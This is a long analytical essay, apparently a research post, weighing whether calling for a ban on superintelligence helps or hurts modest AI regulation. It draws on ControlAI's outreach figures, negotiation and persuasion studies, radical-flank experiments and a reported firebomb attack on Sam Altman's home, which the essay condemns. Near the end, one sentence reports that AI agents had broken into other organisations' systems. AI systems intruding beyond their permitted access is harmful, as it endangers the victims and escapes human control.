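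The numbers come from ControlAI, which publishes its supporters' names, so outsiders can count the signatures. Lawmakers sign a four-sentence statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that specialised AI boosts growth and public services. It warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and urges the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Signing doesn't commit a lawmaker to a ban, a pause or a vote for any bill, and a signatory could support nothing stronger than compulsory audits.

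ControlAI's figures therefore support half of the argument for candour. They show that lawmakers can hear about extinction and still sign a statement that mentions it, which some experts had told Alfour was impossible. They don't show how many would have signed if the last sentence had asked for a prohibition. ControlAI gave these lawmakers a plain description of the danger followed by a mild request, which is close to what an advocate of audits might try.

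A critic who commented on Alfour's essay counted 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. He looked up five of the 35 at random. One had given a speech on superintelligence, and for the other four he found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes and data centres. He also pointed to a motion about AI chatbots that 33 MPs had signed that month, and suspected that a few dozen MPs will sign most things critical of AI. Alfour answered that he had set out to refute the claim that politicians couldn't hear the message, and that the critic had ignored the briefings and the debates. The critic replied that the Lords debate several subjects every working day.

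Members of the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and shares some of its people, wrote a fuller assessment and declared this conflict of interest. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) reports that ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts in December 2024 and had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 of them from Westminster, with about three staff working on British lawmakers. Almost half of the politicians who didn't already support the cause when they met ControlAI signed. Others signed by email or before the meeting began, so the total overstates how many people the briefings converted.

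The assessors compare this with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, roughly half ControlAI's yearly rate. The comparison is generous to ControlAI in one respect, because the assessors rate both groups' requests as equally demanding, although Zero Hour asks for support for a specific bill and ControlAI's statement names none. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, had a larger staff and a public already worried about the climate, and it ended with the Climate Change Act.

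ControlAI's supporters are also mostly backbenchers. Over roughly the same period, the assessors counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. Still, some signatories have gone further. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs, two of them signatories, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and in September he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. More than 70 parliamentarians soon backed the bill in public, according to Miotti (2026), in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, so this count also comes from the campaign, but these parliamentarians were backing a ban.

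Candour was not Alfour's first tactic. ControlAI used to run short campaigns on the EU's AI Act and on deepfakes, partly to get funding started. One commenter accused it of exaggerating the harm of deepfakes because it wanted to slow AI down, which Alfour denied. PauseAI tried something similar. A volunteer who once hoped to recruit people through other grievances told Soares's readers that the group's copyright campaigns got little attention, and that a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI produced no recruits. He now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does. One volunteer's failure to recruit artists is weak evidence about legislators, but it does count against the idea that a softer message is always easier to sell.

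### Standing outside the window

Leahy and Alfour told advocates who feel trapped by the Overton window that they are the window. Officials judge what is reasonable partly by what experts are willing to say, so if every expert waits for the window to move, it won't. MIRI says, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it." Soares thinks a modest bill can even hold the window in place. He argues that by asking for annual safety reports, the sponsors of SB 1047 implied that such reports would roughly solve the problem and that nobody could talk about extinction and be taken seriously.

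Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, argued in June 2026 that experts are bad at predicting where the Overton window will be because they forget where it was. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she wrote that people remember themselves as a little ahead of their time and then apply that memory to today's standards. Her example is gay marriage, which almost no older person around her supported in 2000, though many of them now recall having favoured it. When she began organising in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible, that voters didn't care much about AI and that extinction was too weird for a mass movement. Three years later, she noted, Americans ranked AI danger as more important than abortion or guns, and Mitt Romney, the former presidential candidate, called extinction risk from AI the country's "highest and most urgent national priority".

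The Berkeley experts seem to have been wrong about how weird the subject would remain, but it is harder to establish whether people like Elmore shifted the range of politically acceptable views. Shlegeris credits the change in Washington almost entirely to more capable AI, while Soares says staffers were receptive as early as the summer of 2023. Elmore's best example of a partial pause is the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic, which did not require winning a vote for a ban.

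### When there is little to lose

The remaining argument is about strategy rather than honesty. If alignment is so hard that audits and reporting rules would barely lower the risk, an advocate who loses them by asking for a ban loses almost nothing. MIRI holds roughly this view. Its 2024 end-of-year update calls an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments together suspend frontier research, and its strategists expect ordinary bargaining to reduce strong laws to useless compromises. Miotti likewise dismisses the slowdown proposed by Amodei and other company heads, arguing that reaching superintelligence later does nothing about the threat.

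Much depends on this belief, as two cases with invented figures show. In the first, the risk of catastrophe is 90%, a ban would remove it, and modest measures would cut it by one percentage point. If an advocate's call for a ban makes modest measures 30 percentage points less likely, it adds 0.3 points of risk. The call offsets that if it also makes a ban a third of a point more likely. In the second case, the risk is 50%, a ban would still remove it, and modest measures would cut it to 5%. The same 30-point drop in the chance of modest measures then adds 13.5 points of risk, and the call would have to make a ban 27 points more likely to offset it.

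In a discussion of his post on the Alignment Forum, Christiano suggested that very good scaling policies, properly carried out, might indeed cut the risk about tenfold, because clear signs of dangerous capabilities would probably appear before a catastrophe and companies could respond. A commenter called the number "wild", since the outcome may depend mostly on how hard the underlying problem is. Two advocates who agree entirely about honesty and about politicians could still make different requests because they disagree about how much such policies would reduce the risk.

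While MIRI argues for a worldwide shutdown, it also asks governments and laboratories to take the smaller step of preparing an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, controls over computing power and procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they later decided to. Governments would have to set most of this up well before any ban, and advocates would find it difficult to ask for it if officials had stopped inviting them to meetings.

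## The view that maximal demands help modest ones to pass

MIRI's difficulty would shrink if one organisation demanded the shutdown and another, which officials were still willing to meet, asked for the off-switch. Many people in the debate favour this kind of division of labour. They want groups like PauseAI to call for a halt so that other groups can win audits and outside testing, which officials will then see as the moderate choice. Someone can hold this view without expecting a ban ever to pass.

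Elmore argued for this view in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum. She had come from animal advocacy, where campaigners distinguish an inside game of working within institutions from an outside game of pressuring them. She thought AI safety had played only the inside game. The Humane League, which persuades meat companies to promise better treatment of animals, also holds protests, and the more radical Direct Action Everywhere breaks into farms to film conditions. Companies sign the promises, she argued, when signing is better for them than the alternative. She expected the same of AI companies, which with enough public pressure "might be begging" outside evaluators to test their models.

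A former Humane League employee gave a more cautious account of the same movement. Radical groups may well have helped animals overall, they wrote, but many of the tangible changes came from modest requests, which kept public support and which companies were willing to adopt. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter was glad that PauseAI existed but warned that opponents can quote the first four words of "I want a Pause, but I am willing to negotiate" and drop the rest. Another user replied that if the whole field asks only for basic reporting and transparency, nobody is making room for other demands.

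Elmore and one of her readers also disagreed about PETA, the animal rights group known for its provocative stunts. She thinks people move towards PETA's position while telling themselves they hate it, and then credit moderate groups. He guessed that PETA does more harm than good, though he wasn't sure. Experiments on radical groups and records of past campaigns provide direct evidence on that question. But the case for a division of labour also relies on ideas about bargaining that only partly apply to legislation.

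### Anchors

An anchor is an opening figure that pulls later judgements towards itself. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though everyone could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

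First offers in a negotiation seem to work similarly. Hannes Petrowsky and his colleagues pooled 90 studies with more than 16,000 participants and found that people who opened with more ambitious offers generally got better terms. In *The start of the deal*, an article published by the Swiss business school IMD, the researchers estimate that an ambitious offer does better than a moderate one about 75% of the time. This is encouraging if a ban is the opening offer and audits are the settlement.

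In the same studies, ambitious offers also led to more negotiations that ended without a deal, and the people who received them were less satisfied. In two further experiments with about 2,100 people, Petrowsky's team traced both effects to anger. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School suspects that the research has made bold opening offers look better than they are. According to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, he objects that some studies left out failed negotiations, and that volunteers in an experiment may want a deal more than real negotiators do. Petrowsky's team addressed the first objection by including failed negotiations.

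Bazerman's second complaint matters more for AI law. When a house sale falls through, the buyer and seller both lose something, but when talks over an AI bill fail, the law stays as it is, which suits the bill's opponents. An opening demand that angers them gives them an easy way to reach that outcome.

Prices also lie on a single scale, so a low bid and a high one can meet in the middle. IMD notes that anchoring is strongest when there are few issues to settle and weakens as the negotiation grows more complex. An AI bill has definitions, thresholds, penalties and an enforcing agency, and it isn't obvious what lies halfway between an audit and a prohibition. Opponents of regulation can also anchor with extreme demands, such as the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate struck out in 2025.

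Elmore had a slightly different anchor in mind. She wanted people to compare every proposal with a world that isn't building artificial general intelligence, rather than with the world as it is. People tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. If they expect ever stronger AI, any restriction looks like a loss, but if they think of its absence as normal, the companies have to justify the change. This could help an advocate of audits even if nobody bargains over a ban. But Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers had no stake in the answer and probably little idea of it, whereas a senator with data centres in his state has a stake and is harder to persuade.

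### Refusing once, then agreeing

The door-in-the-face technique is to make a request so large that the listener refuses, and then to make the smaller request one wanted granted. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues tested it at Arizona State University and published the results in 1975. When they asked students only to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo, about 17% agreed. They first asked other students to volunteer with young offenders every week for two years. These students declined, and half of them then agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini's explanation was that the person asking appears to have made a concession, so the listener feels obliged to reciprocate.

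The finding has held up better than much of social psychology. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment at the University of Cologne and found compliance rates close to the original ones. They approached 410 people, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, which Genschow wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

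But the average effect across many studies is small. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and people agreeing to a request (89 comparisons), and 0.08 between using it and people doing what they had agreed to (53 comparisons). If about half of all people asked agree, a correlation of 0.14 means that roughly 57% agree when the technique is used and 43% when it isn't. On the same assumption, the gap for following through is about 54% to 46%. The smaller effect is the relevant one for passing legislation, which depends on legislators' votes rather than their supportive words in meetings.

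An advocate who asks for a ban, hears no, and asks for audits in the same half-hour would be using the technique much as Cialdini did. A movement can't easily do this, because one organisation asks for the ban and another for the audits. Cialdini's team tested a similar arrangement in their second experiment. About 55% of students agreed to the small request when the same person had first made a large one, compared with a little under a third of those who heard only the small request. When a different person made the small request after the large one, only about 10% agreed. Each group had about 20 students, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the results suggest that a stranger's extreme request brings the next person no goodwill and may reduce it.

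So a movement that wants the benefit of a visible concession needs the same speaker to make both requests, and opponents can then quote that speaker as wanting a ban. If it uses different speakers to protect the moderate one, it loses that benefit.

Opponents may ignore the separation between groups anyway. A campaigner against fur farming told Elmore's readers that when he mentioned his work, people often said they disliked his group's tactics of throwing paint on coats and letting animals out of cages, though his group had never done either. These were neutral or sympathetic acquaintances with nothing to gain from the mistake. A lobbyist against audits has much to gain from presenting every safety group as one party, and a party that asks for both audits and a ban hasn't conceded anything.

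Timing is also a problem. An earlier review, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found that the technique worked only when little time passed between the two requests, while bills take months or years. The review also covered the opposite approach, foot-in-the-door, which starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one. Its effect was about as small (a correlation of 0.17, against 0.15 for the first technique), but it didn't depend on the delay. If either technique transfers to legislation, this favours Leicht's plan of starting small.

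### The threat of something worse

A company might accept audits because it fears a ban, regardless of who is asking for either. This argument doesn't rely on a quirk of judgement or a feeling of obligation, so it should carry over from the laboratory to Congress better than the others. But it only works if the company thinks a ban could pass, since otherwise it has no reason to accept audits to avoid one.

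The chance of a ban needn't be high for a company to prefer modest rules. Suppose audits would cost it 1 unit and a ban would cost it 1,000. If fighting the audits raises the chance of a ban by more than 0.1 percentage points, the company does better on average by accepting them. A ban on superintelligence would rule out much of what investors hope AI companies will become, so even a remote prospect of one could be reason enough to make concessions.

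The argument also requires that accepting the audits make the ban less likely, a condition its advocates tend to skip. The Humane League's campaigns meet this condition because the campaigners can carry out the threat themselves, by protesting against a company, and can stop when the company signs. PauseAI can't pass a law, and it wouldn't stop asking for one if a developer let in auditors. Yudkowsky and Soares think audits would do little good, so they could hardly promise to be satisfied with them. A company might expect auditors to find the evidence that gets a ban passed, and then the threat of a ban would give it a reason to resist audits harder.

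Legislators are in a better position to make such a bargain. A committee chair who could bring a ban to a vote might agree not to if the companies stopped opposing an audit bill. With the Sanders and Casar bill still in committee, no chair had yet made that threat credible. Companies plan for more than one Congress, though, and a bill with no chance of passing this year can still worry an investor thinking about 2029.

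### Whether the two groups are on one side

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute disputes the idea, which all these arguments rely on, that there is a single movement with a radical wing and a moderate one. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) divides people who worry about AI into those who want to race to superintelligence safely, usually because they think somebody will build it anyway, and those who don't want a race at all. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Tegmark offered the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* to the head of every American frontier company, and none signed. He says people in the racing camp tend to prefer voluntary commitments, while the others want binding standards like those for medicines.

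A commenter on Tegmark's post objected more sharply that the old alliance had grouped people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, with people who don't, and that the two are trying to do "very different things". If so, the racing camp's modest proposals aren't a partial version of what ban advocates want. A reader from OpenAI, for example, favours thoughtful regulation and thinks transparency is essential, but he wouldn't sign the statement because he expects a prohibition to drive development into secrecy and so defeat the purpose of audits.

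Other readers thought Tegmark had divided the camps in the wrong place. One suggested that the camps differ mainly in what they think is feasible. Some people work on making superintelligence safe because they think the race can't be stopped, while others work on stopping the race because they think safety is impossible under racing conditions. On this account, the camps could share a goal, and new information might lead people in either camp to switch sides. Another reader replied that many people who say they want both approaches actually support racing.

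Tegmark's objection weakens the bargaining arguments less than it first seems to. A company that fears a ban may settle for audits even if the people calling for audits despise the people calling for a ban. An advocate who thinks superintelligence would be a catastrophe, but asks for binding audits because she can get them, also belongs in his second camp, so his two camps don't correspond to asking for bans and asking for audits. The objection does change who should welcome the result. If ban campaigners frighten companies into accepting weak rules that let the race continue, people in the racing camp have gained a law they like, and the campaigners may have gained very little.

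### When calling for a ban pays

Whether a particular person should want ban advocacy therefore depends on how much she values each outcome, as well as on how likely each one is. It pays if

Considering only its effects on which measures pass, calling for a ban is worthwhile if the expected benefit from making a ban more likely, plus the expected benefit from making modest measures more likely, exceeds the expected loss from making modest measures less likely. Each expected benefit or loss is the change in the chance that a measure passes multiplied by the value of that measure.

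Calling for a ban can raise the chance that modest measures pass, through anchoring, threats and the like, but it can also lower that chance if officials stop listening or opponents find something to quote. Leicht thinks the loss is large and the rise in the chance of a ban is near zero. MIRI values a ban so much more than modest measures that the loss hardly matters. People who favour a division of labour think the gain is at least as big as the loss, and if they are right, ban advocacy is worthwhile for anyone who would like a ban at all. The OpenAI reader has to count a ban as a harm, so for him the campaign is worthwhile only if it helps modest measures by enough to make up for the added risk of a prohibition.

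In an invented example, a campaign makes a ban 1 percentage point more likely. It makes a modest law 5 points more likely through bargaining but 15 points less likely by alienating officials. Each percentage point of the modest law's chance of passing is worth 1 unit.

| Effect of the campaign | If a ban is worth 20 modest laws | If a ban is worth 2 modest laws |
|---|---|---|
| Ban 1 point more likely | +20 | +2 |
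| Modest law 5 points more likely | +5 | +5 |
| Modest law 15 points less likely | −15 | −15 |
| Total | +10 | −8 |

Both readers agree about every political effect but reach opposite conclusions because they value a ban differently. For the reader who thinks a ban is worth 20 modest laws, the campaign breaks even if it makes a ban half a percentage point more likely. For the other reader, it has to make a ban 5 points more likely, which would be a large effect for any campaign.

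How many modest laws a ban is worth depends largely on beliefs about alignment. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that alignment is either too hard to solve in time or manageable. If it is too hard, building superintelligence ends in catastrophe whatever the auditors find. If it is manageable, careless companies cause a catastrophe 20% of the time, and audits cut that to 10%. A ban prevents the catastrophe in either case. Someone sure that alignment is manageable thinks a ban removes 20 percentage points of risk and audits remove 10, so a ban is worth 2 modest laws. Someone who gives a 64% chance that it is too hard thinks a ban removes about 71 points and audits under 4, so a ban is worth about 20. At a 50% chance a ban is worth 12 modest laws, and at 90% it is worth 92.

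The sum leaves out the good that superintelligence might do, which a ban would postpone or prevent. Someone who expects a lot of good from it should give a ban a lower value, perhaps below zero if she is also confident about alignment. The sum also assumes that the ban works. If only the United States stopped, or inspectors missed some secret projects, a ban might prevent only half of the catastrophes, and every ratio would halve. The reader who gives a 64% chance that alignment is too hard would then think a ban worth about 10 modest laws, and by her estimate the campaign in the table would produce almost no net gain or loss.

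## Experiments on how radical groups affect support for moderate ones

Another argument for a division of labour is that the public may warm to a moderate group after seeing a radical one. In 1975 the political scientist Jo Freeman described revolutionary women's groups as a "radical flank" that could make other feminists look respectable. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 study of donations to civil rights organisations.

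Haines followed the outside income of seven civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970. He placed the National Urban League and the NAACP at the moderate end of his scale, and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee at the radical end. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, when it should have fallen if militancy had caused a white backlash against the whole movement. The outside income of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates raise money. He also noted that Congress passed the major civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a racial crisis, and that those laws granted long-standing demands of the NAACP and the Urban League.

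The data are weaker than Waging Nonviolence (2022), a magazine about protest movements, suggested when it cited this work and called the theory "fairly well demonstrated in history". Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's later book, points out that 46% of the income figures are estimates or missing. Much of the gap comes from CORE and Martin Luther King's organisation, which wouldn't share their financial records, so the moderates' figures are better than the average. But even complete and accurate records couldn't show what donors would have given if there had been no radicals. Donations might have risen anyway, because the economy was growing and television was showing the country how Southern police treated peaceful marchers. Causation could also run the other way, since a group may turn militant because a moderate rival is already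 winning the attention and the money. And Haines's radicals differed from his moderates in both aims and methods, so the records can't show which difference affected donors.

Other historical evidence is mixed. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite research on the Texas women's movement, where an open quarrel let moderates distance themselves from radicals and get politicians to listen to them. Chenoweth and Schock also compared 106 mostly nonviolent campaigns and found no general pattern in how armed groups fighting for the same cause affected them. The armed groups helped some campaigns and harmed others.

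### What extreme protest costs the protesters

Experiments can show cause and effect because researchers randomly assign who reads about which protest. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six such experiments in 2020, on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, people identified less with a movement after learning of extreme protests, which the team defined as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The team called this the activist's dilemma, because the protests that attract attention also reduce support for the movement.

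*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, which reports three related experiments, counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, alongside blocking traffic and damaging property. This definition matters for AI campaigners, who mostly obey the law, because the organisers of a legal march could still lose support if the marchers shouted abuse at a named chief executive.

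### Radical methods and radical demands

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Each participant read about a campaign group and then about a moderate group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group was always the same. The researchers varied the campaign group's demand and its methods separately, which gave four versions.

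One experiment, with 1,116 people, featured a campaign group that wanted either better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating, or a complete end to eating animals and using their by-products. The group either held peaceful demonstrations and teach-ins, or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over streets and meat lorries, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The other experiment, with 1,656 people, featured a climate campaign group that wanted either to phase fossil fuels out of cars and buildings over 15 years, or to end all use of them within a year. Its members either marched and taught, or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

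The table gives average support for the moderate group in each version.

| Campaign group's demand and methods | Animal experiment (7-point scale) | Climate experiment (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate demand, peaceful methods | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful methods | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Moderate demand, radical methods | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical methods | 5.17 | 72.8 |

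Averaged over both demands, reading about radical methods raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points in the animal experiment and 3.8 points in the climate one. Each gain is about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. About 54% of the time, a random participant who had read about radical methods would be more supportive than a random participant who had not. The gains probably come from contrast, since participants also rated the moderate group's methods as less radical after reading about stone-throwing.

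Radical demands had no detectable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. In the animal experiment, people identified slightly more with the moderate group when the campaign group's demand was radical, but the climate experiment didn't reproduce this. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public trusts actions more than mission statements, which any group can word to suit itself.

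PauseAI and ControlAI belong in the table's second row, because they make a drastic demand through letters, briefings and lawful marches. Support for the moderate group was slightly higher in that row than in the top one, by 0.2 points in the animal experiment and 1.8 in the climate one, but chance could easily produce gaps of that size. If the four versions had about equal numbers of readers, the climate result is compatible with anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of about 5.5. The experiments therefore provide little evidence that ban campaigners make auditors look reasonable, or that the public blames moderates for what radicals say, as Leicht expects.

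In the animal experiment, the demand to end all use of animals did hurt the group that made it, lowering support for the group from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical methods caused. Most Americans eat meat and nobody yet uses a superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence may repel them less than a ban on using animals. The size of the drop is therefore weak evidence about AI, but a group that asks for a ban to help its moderate allies may lose some support itself.

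The design favoured the moderates in several ways. Participants read about both groups within minutes, which sharpens the contrast, whereas someone who hears about them months apart may remember only that AI campaigners are extreme. The door-in-the-face technique also weakens when there is a delay between the two requests. Nobody in the experiments claimed that the two groups were really one. Simpson and colleagues expect that an opponent who convinced people of this would shrink the benefit and could even turn it into a loss. They also found a trace of guilt by association in the climate experiment. After they controlled for participants' impressions of what other people thought of the moderate group, the remaining effect of radical methods on support for it was negative.

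The experiments also measured support for an organisation, which can differ from support for its policies. Reading about radical methods did not make participants less favourable to climate policy or to eating less meat, but the researchers report no gain either. An advocate who wants an audit law might become better liked without gaining support for the law.

### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

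A real campaign provided a less artificial test. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a British group that opposes new fossil fuel projects, spent five days disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing its overhead gantries. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 people just before the protests and 1,415 of them again afterwards. The survey asked what they thought of Friends of the Earth, an older environmental group that uses conventional methods.

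The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007), but the link was weak. Average awareness rose by 0.21 on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 more support, so even if the whole link is causal, greater awareness accounts for about a third of the average rise in support.

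Awareness of Just Stop Oil may not have caused the greater support for the environmental charity. The annual UN climate conference, COP27, took place during the same fortnight, so people who followed climate news more closely would have heard more about radical and moderate groups alike. Social Change Lab replies that, in that case, awareness of Just Stop Oil should also have gone with greater support for climate policies, and it didn't. The reply has some force, but a reader raised a different problem. In the second survey, 92% of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. Some may have said so to seem well informed, and the same people may also like to express support for an environmental charity.

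The link with support for climate policy was slightly negative, though again chance could explain it. There were also signs of polarisation. Among people who felt little in common with Friends of the Earth, those who knew more about Just Stop Oil tended to support climate policy less, while among Friends of the Earth sympathisers they tended to support it more. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared people with one another, but not when they looked at how individuals changed over the fortnight.

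Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* describes three surveys of about 2,000 people each, conducted during an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign in spring 2022, when protesters were mainly blockading oil depots. The surveys found no fall in support for climate policies. The researchers guess that people mind a blocked depot less than a blocked commute. Blockading an AI laboratory would be similar to blockading a depot, since few members of the public need to get into either.

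The researchers caution that the effect may work best in large movements where people can easily tell the radicals from the moderates. Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades, but few voters could name METR or say how it differs from PauseAI.

### Replications

The largest later test found no benefit for moderates. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Apart from a control group, participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the protesters, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. Reading about extreme protest didn't make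 participants warmer towards a more moderate climate group. With groups of roughly equal size, the experiment should have detected a benefit as large as the one Simpson and colleagues measured.

Smaller studies have found mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about a campaign over sustainable food at a British university (485 participants) or one against fracking in the United States (455). The presence of a radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British study. In the American study, it lowered support for the radicals and left support for the moderates about the same. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the choice of tactics. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two experiments by Nylund and his colleagues, with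 178 Australian students and 511 British adults. Blockades and spray paint made people like the activists less, but the team found no evidence that these tactics reduced support for the wider climate movement.

The best supported result is that radical methods reduce support for the protesters who use them. In some experiments they also increase support for moderates, but only slightly, and the French study gives some reason to think they may reduce support for the policy as well. Only Simpson and colleagues varied the demands separately from the methods. They found that radical demands neither helped nor harmed the moderates, and this result bears most directly on calls for a ban.

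None of these studies was about AI, but one that was would be simple to design. Some participants would read about campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence and others about campaigners who want incident reporting. All would then give their views on compulsory audits and on an organisation that proposes them. To test Leicht's fear, the researchers would add an opponent's statement that both groups share donors and want the same thing, and leave a few weeks between the two readings. It would be better still to recruit legislative staff, who know the organisations and meet their lobbyists, because ordinary participants' answers could indicate public opinion but not which organisations staff would agree to meet again.

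### Blockades and hunger strikes

Stop AI, a small group in the AI movement, has radical methods as well as a radical demand. It wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and accepted arrest. PauseAI is a separate organisation that keeps its protests legal. In September 2025, activists went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and Google DeepMind's in London, asking the companies to stop the AI race.

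Blockading an office is similar to the office occupation in the French experiment, so Stop AI should expect to lose support by doing it. It is much less certain whether PauseAI or an auditing organisation would gain any. The animal experiment gives a small reason for doubt, because Stop AI's methods and demand are both radical. In that experiment, radical methods added 0.42 points to the moderates' support when the campaign group's demand was moderate, but only 0.05 when its demand was also radical. That difference may be due to chance, and the climate experiment showed a weaker version of it.

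Hunger strikes fit the research less well. They harm the striker and barely inconvenience anyone else, so they don't meet Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's definition of extreme protest. But they are unusual, and the broader definition that covers inflammatory rhetoric also covers actions that strongly violate social norms. We can't firmly predict from the experiments whether onlookers will see a hunger striker as dangerous or as brave enough to act on her beliefs.

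### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors say that early on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old from Texas who feared extinction from AI threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he then allegedly travelled three miles to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill the people inside. Nobody was hurt. Henrys' *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* reports that, according to the US Justice Department, he was carrying a document that called for crimes against AI executives and investors and had a section on "our impending extinction". He faces charges including attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*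 (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and that new details emerged about his mental health.

Safety groups immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Some people online were calling the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI responded in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. According to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), the group said that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as ambiguous. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both organisations faced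 questions about him and said he had never been a member.

In Simpson and colleagues' terms, the attack made PauseAI the moderate group by comparison, because it holds marches and the suspect allegedly used a firebomb. Their result would predict a slight gain in support for PauseAI, especially since it publicly disowned him. But their participants read about two organisations with different names. A lone attacker has no organisation, so onlookers have to decide where he belongs, and the nearest candidate was PauseAI, whose server he had used. Publicly available messages made that link easy to draw, however small his part in the group had been.

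Some officials blamed how people talk about AI rather than any one group. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, said the attack should make the country reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That criticism applies to anyone who says publicly that AI companies may kill everyone, including an advocate who asks only for audits. Altman was milder, calling fear about AI justified and asking people to calm their rhetoric and tactics. KRDO, a Colorado news station, quoted a commentator who said it was "not unusual" for such movements to produce a radical flank.

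Measuring the damage from the April firebomb attack would require a survey like Social Change Lab's, which questioned the same people before and after, and nobody could have planned one because the attack came without warning. Later events give only a rough indication. Within five months of the attack, Sanders and Casar had introduced their bill and Alex Sobel had brought his to Parliament, so some politicians were still willing to take up the subject. By then, though, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and any support the bills gained from those incidents might have been greater without the attack.

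## The nuclear freeze and the campaigns for disarmament

The longest of those studies followed people for a few weeks, and none examined what happened when a demand reached a legislature. The American nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s did reach Congress. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and millions of people voted for it. Ronald Reagan's administration wanted to build new missiles first and negotiate later. Congress never adopted the freeze, but within a few years the two governments began signing treaties to cut their arsenals. Historians still disagree about how much the campaign contributed to those treaties.

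### A demand designed for a majority

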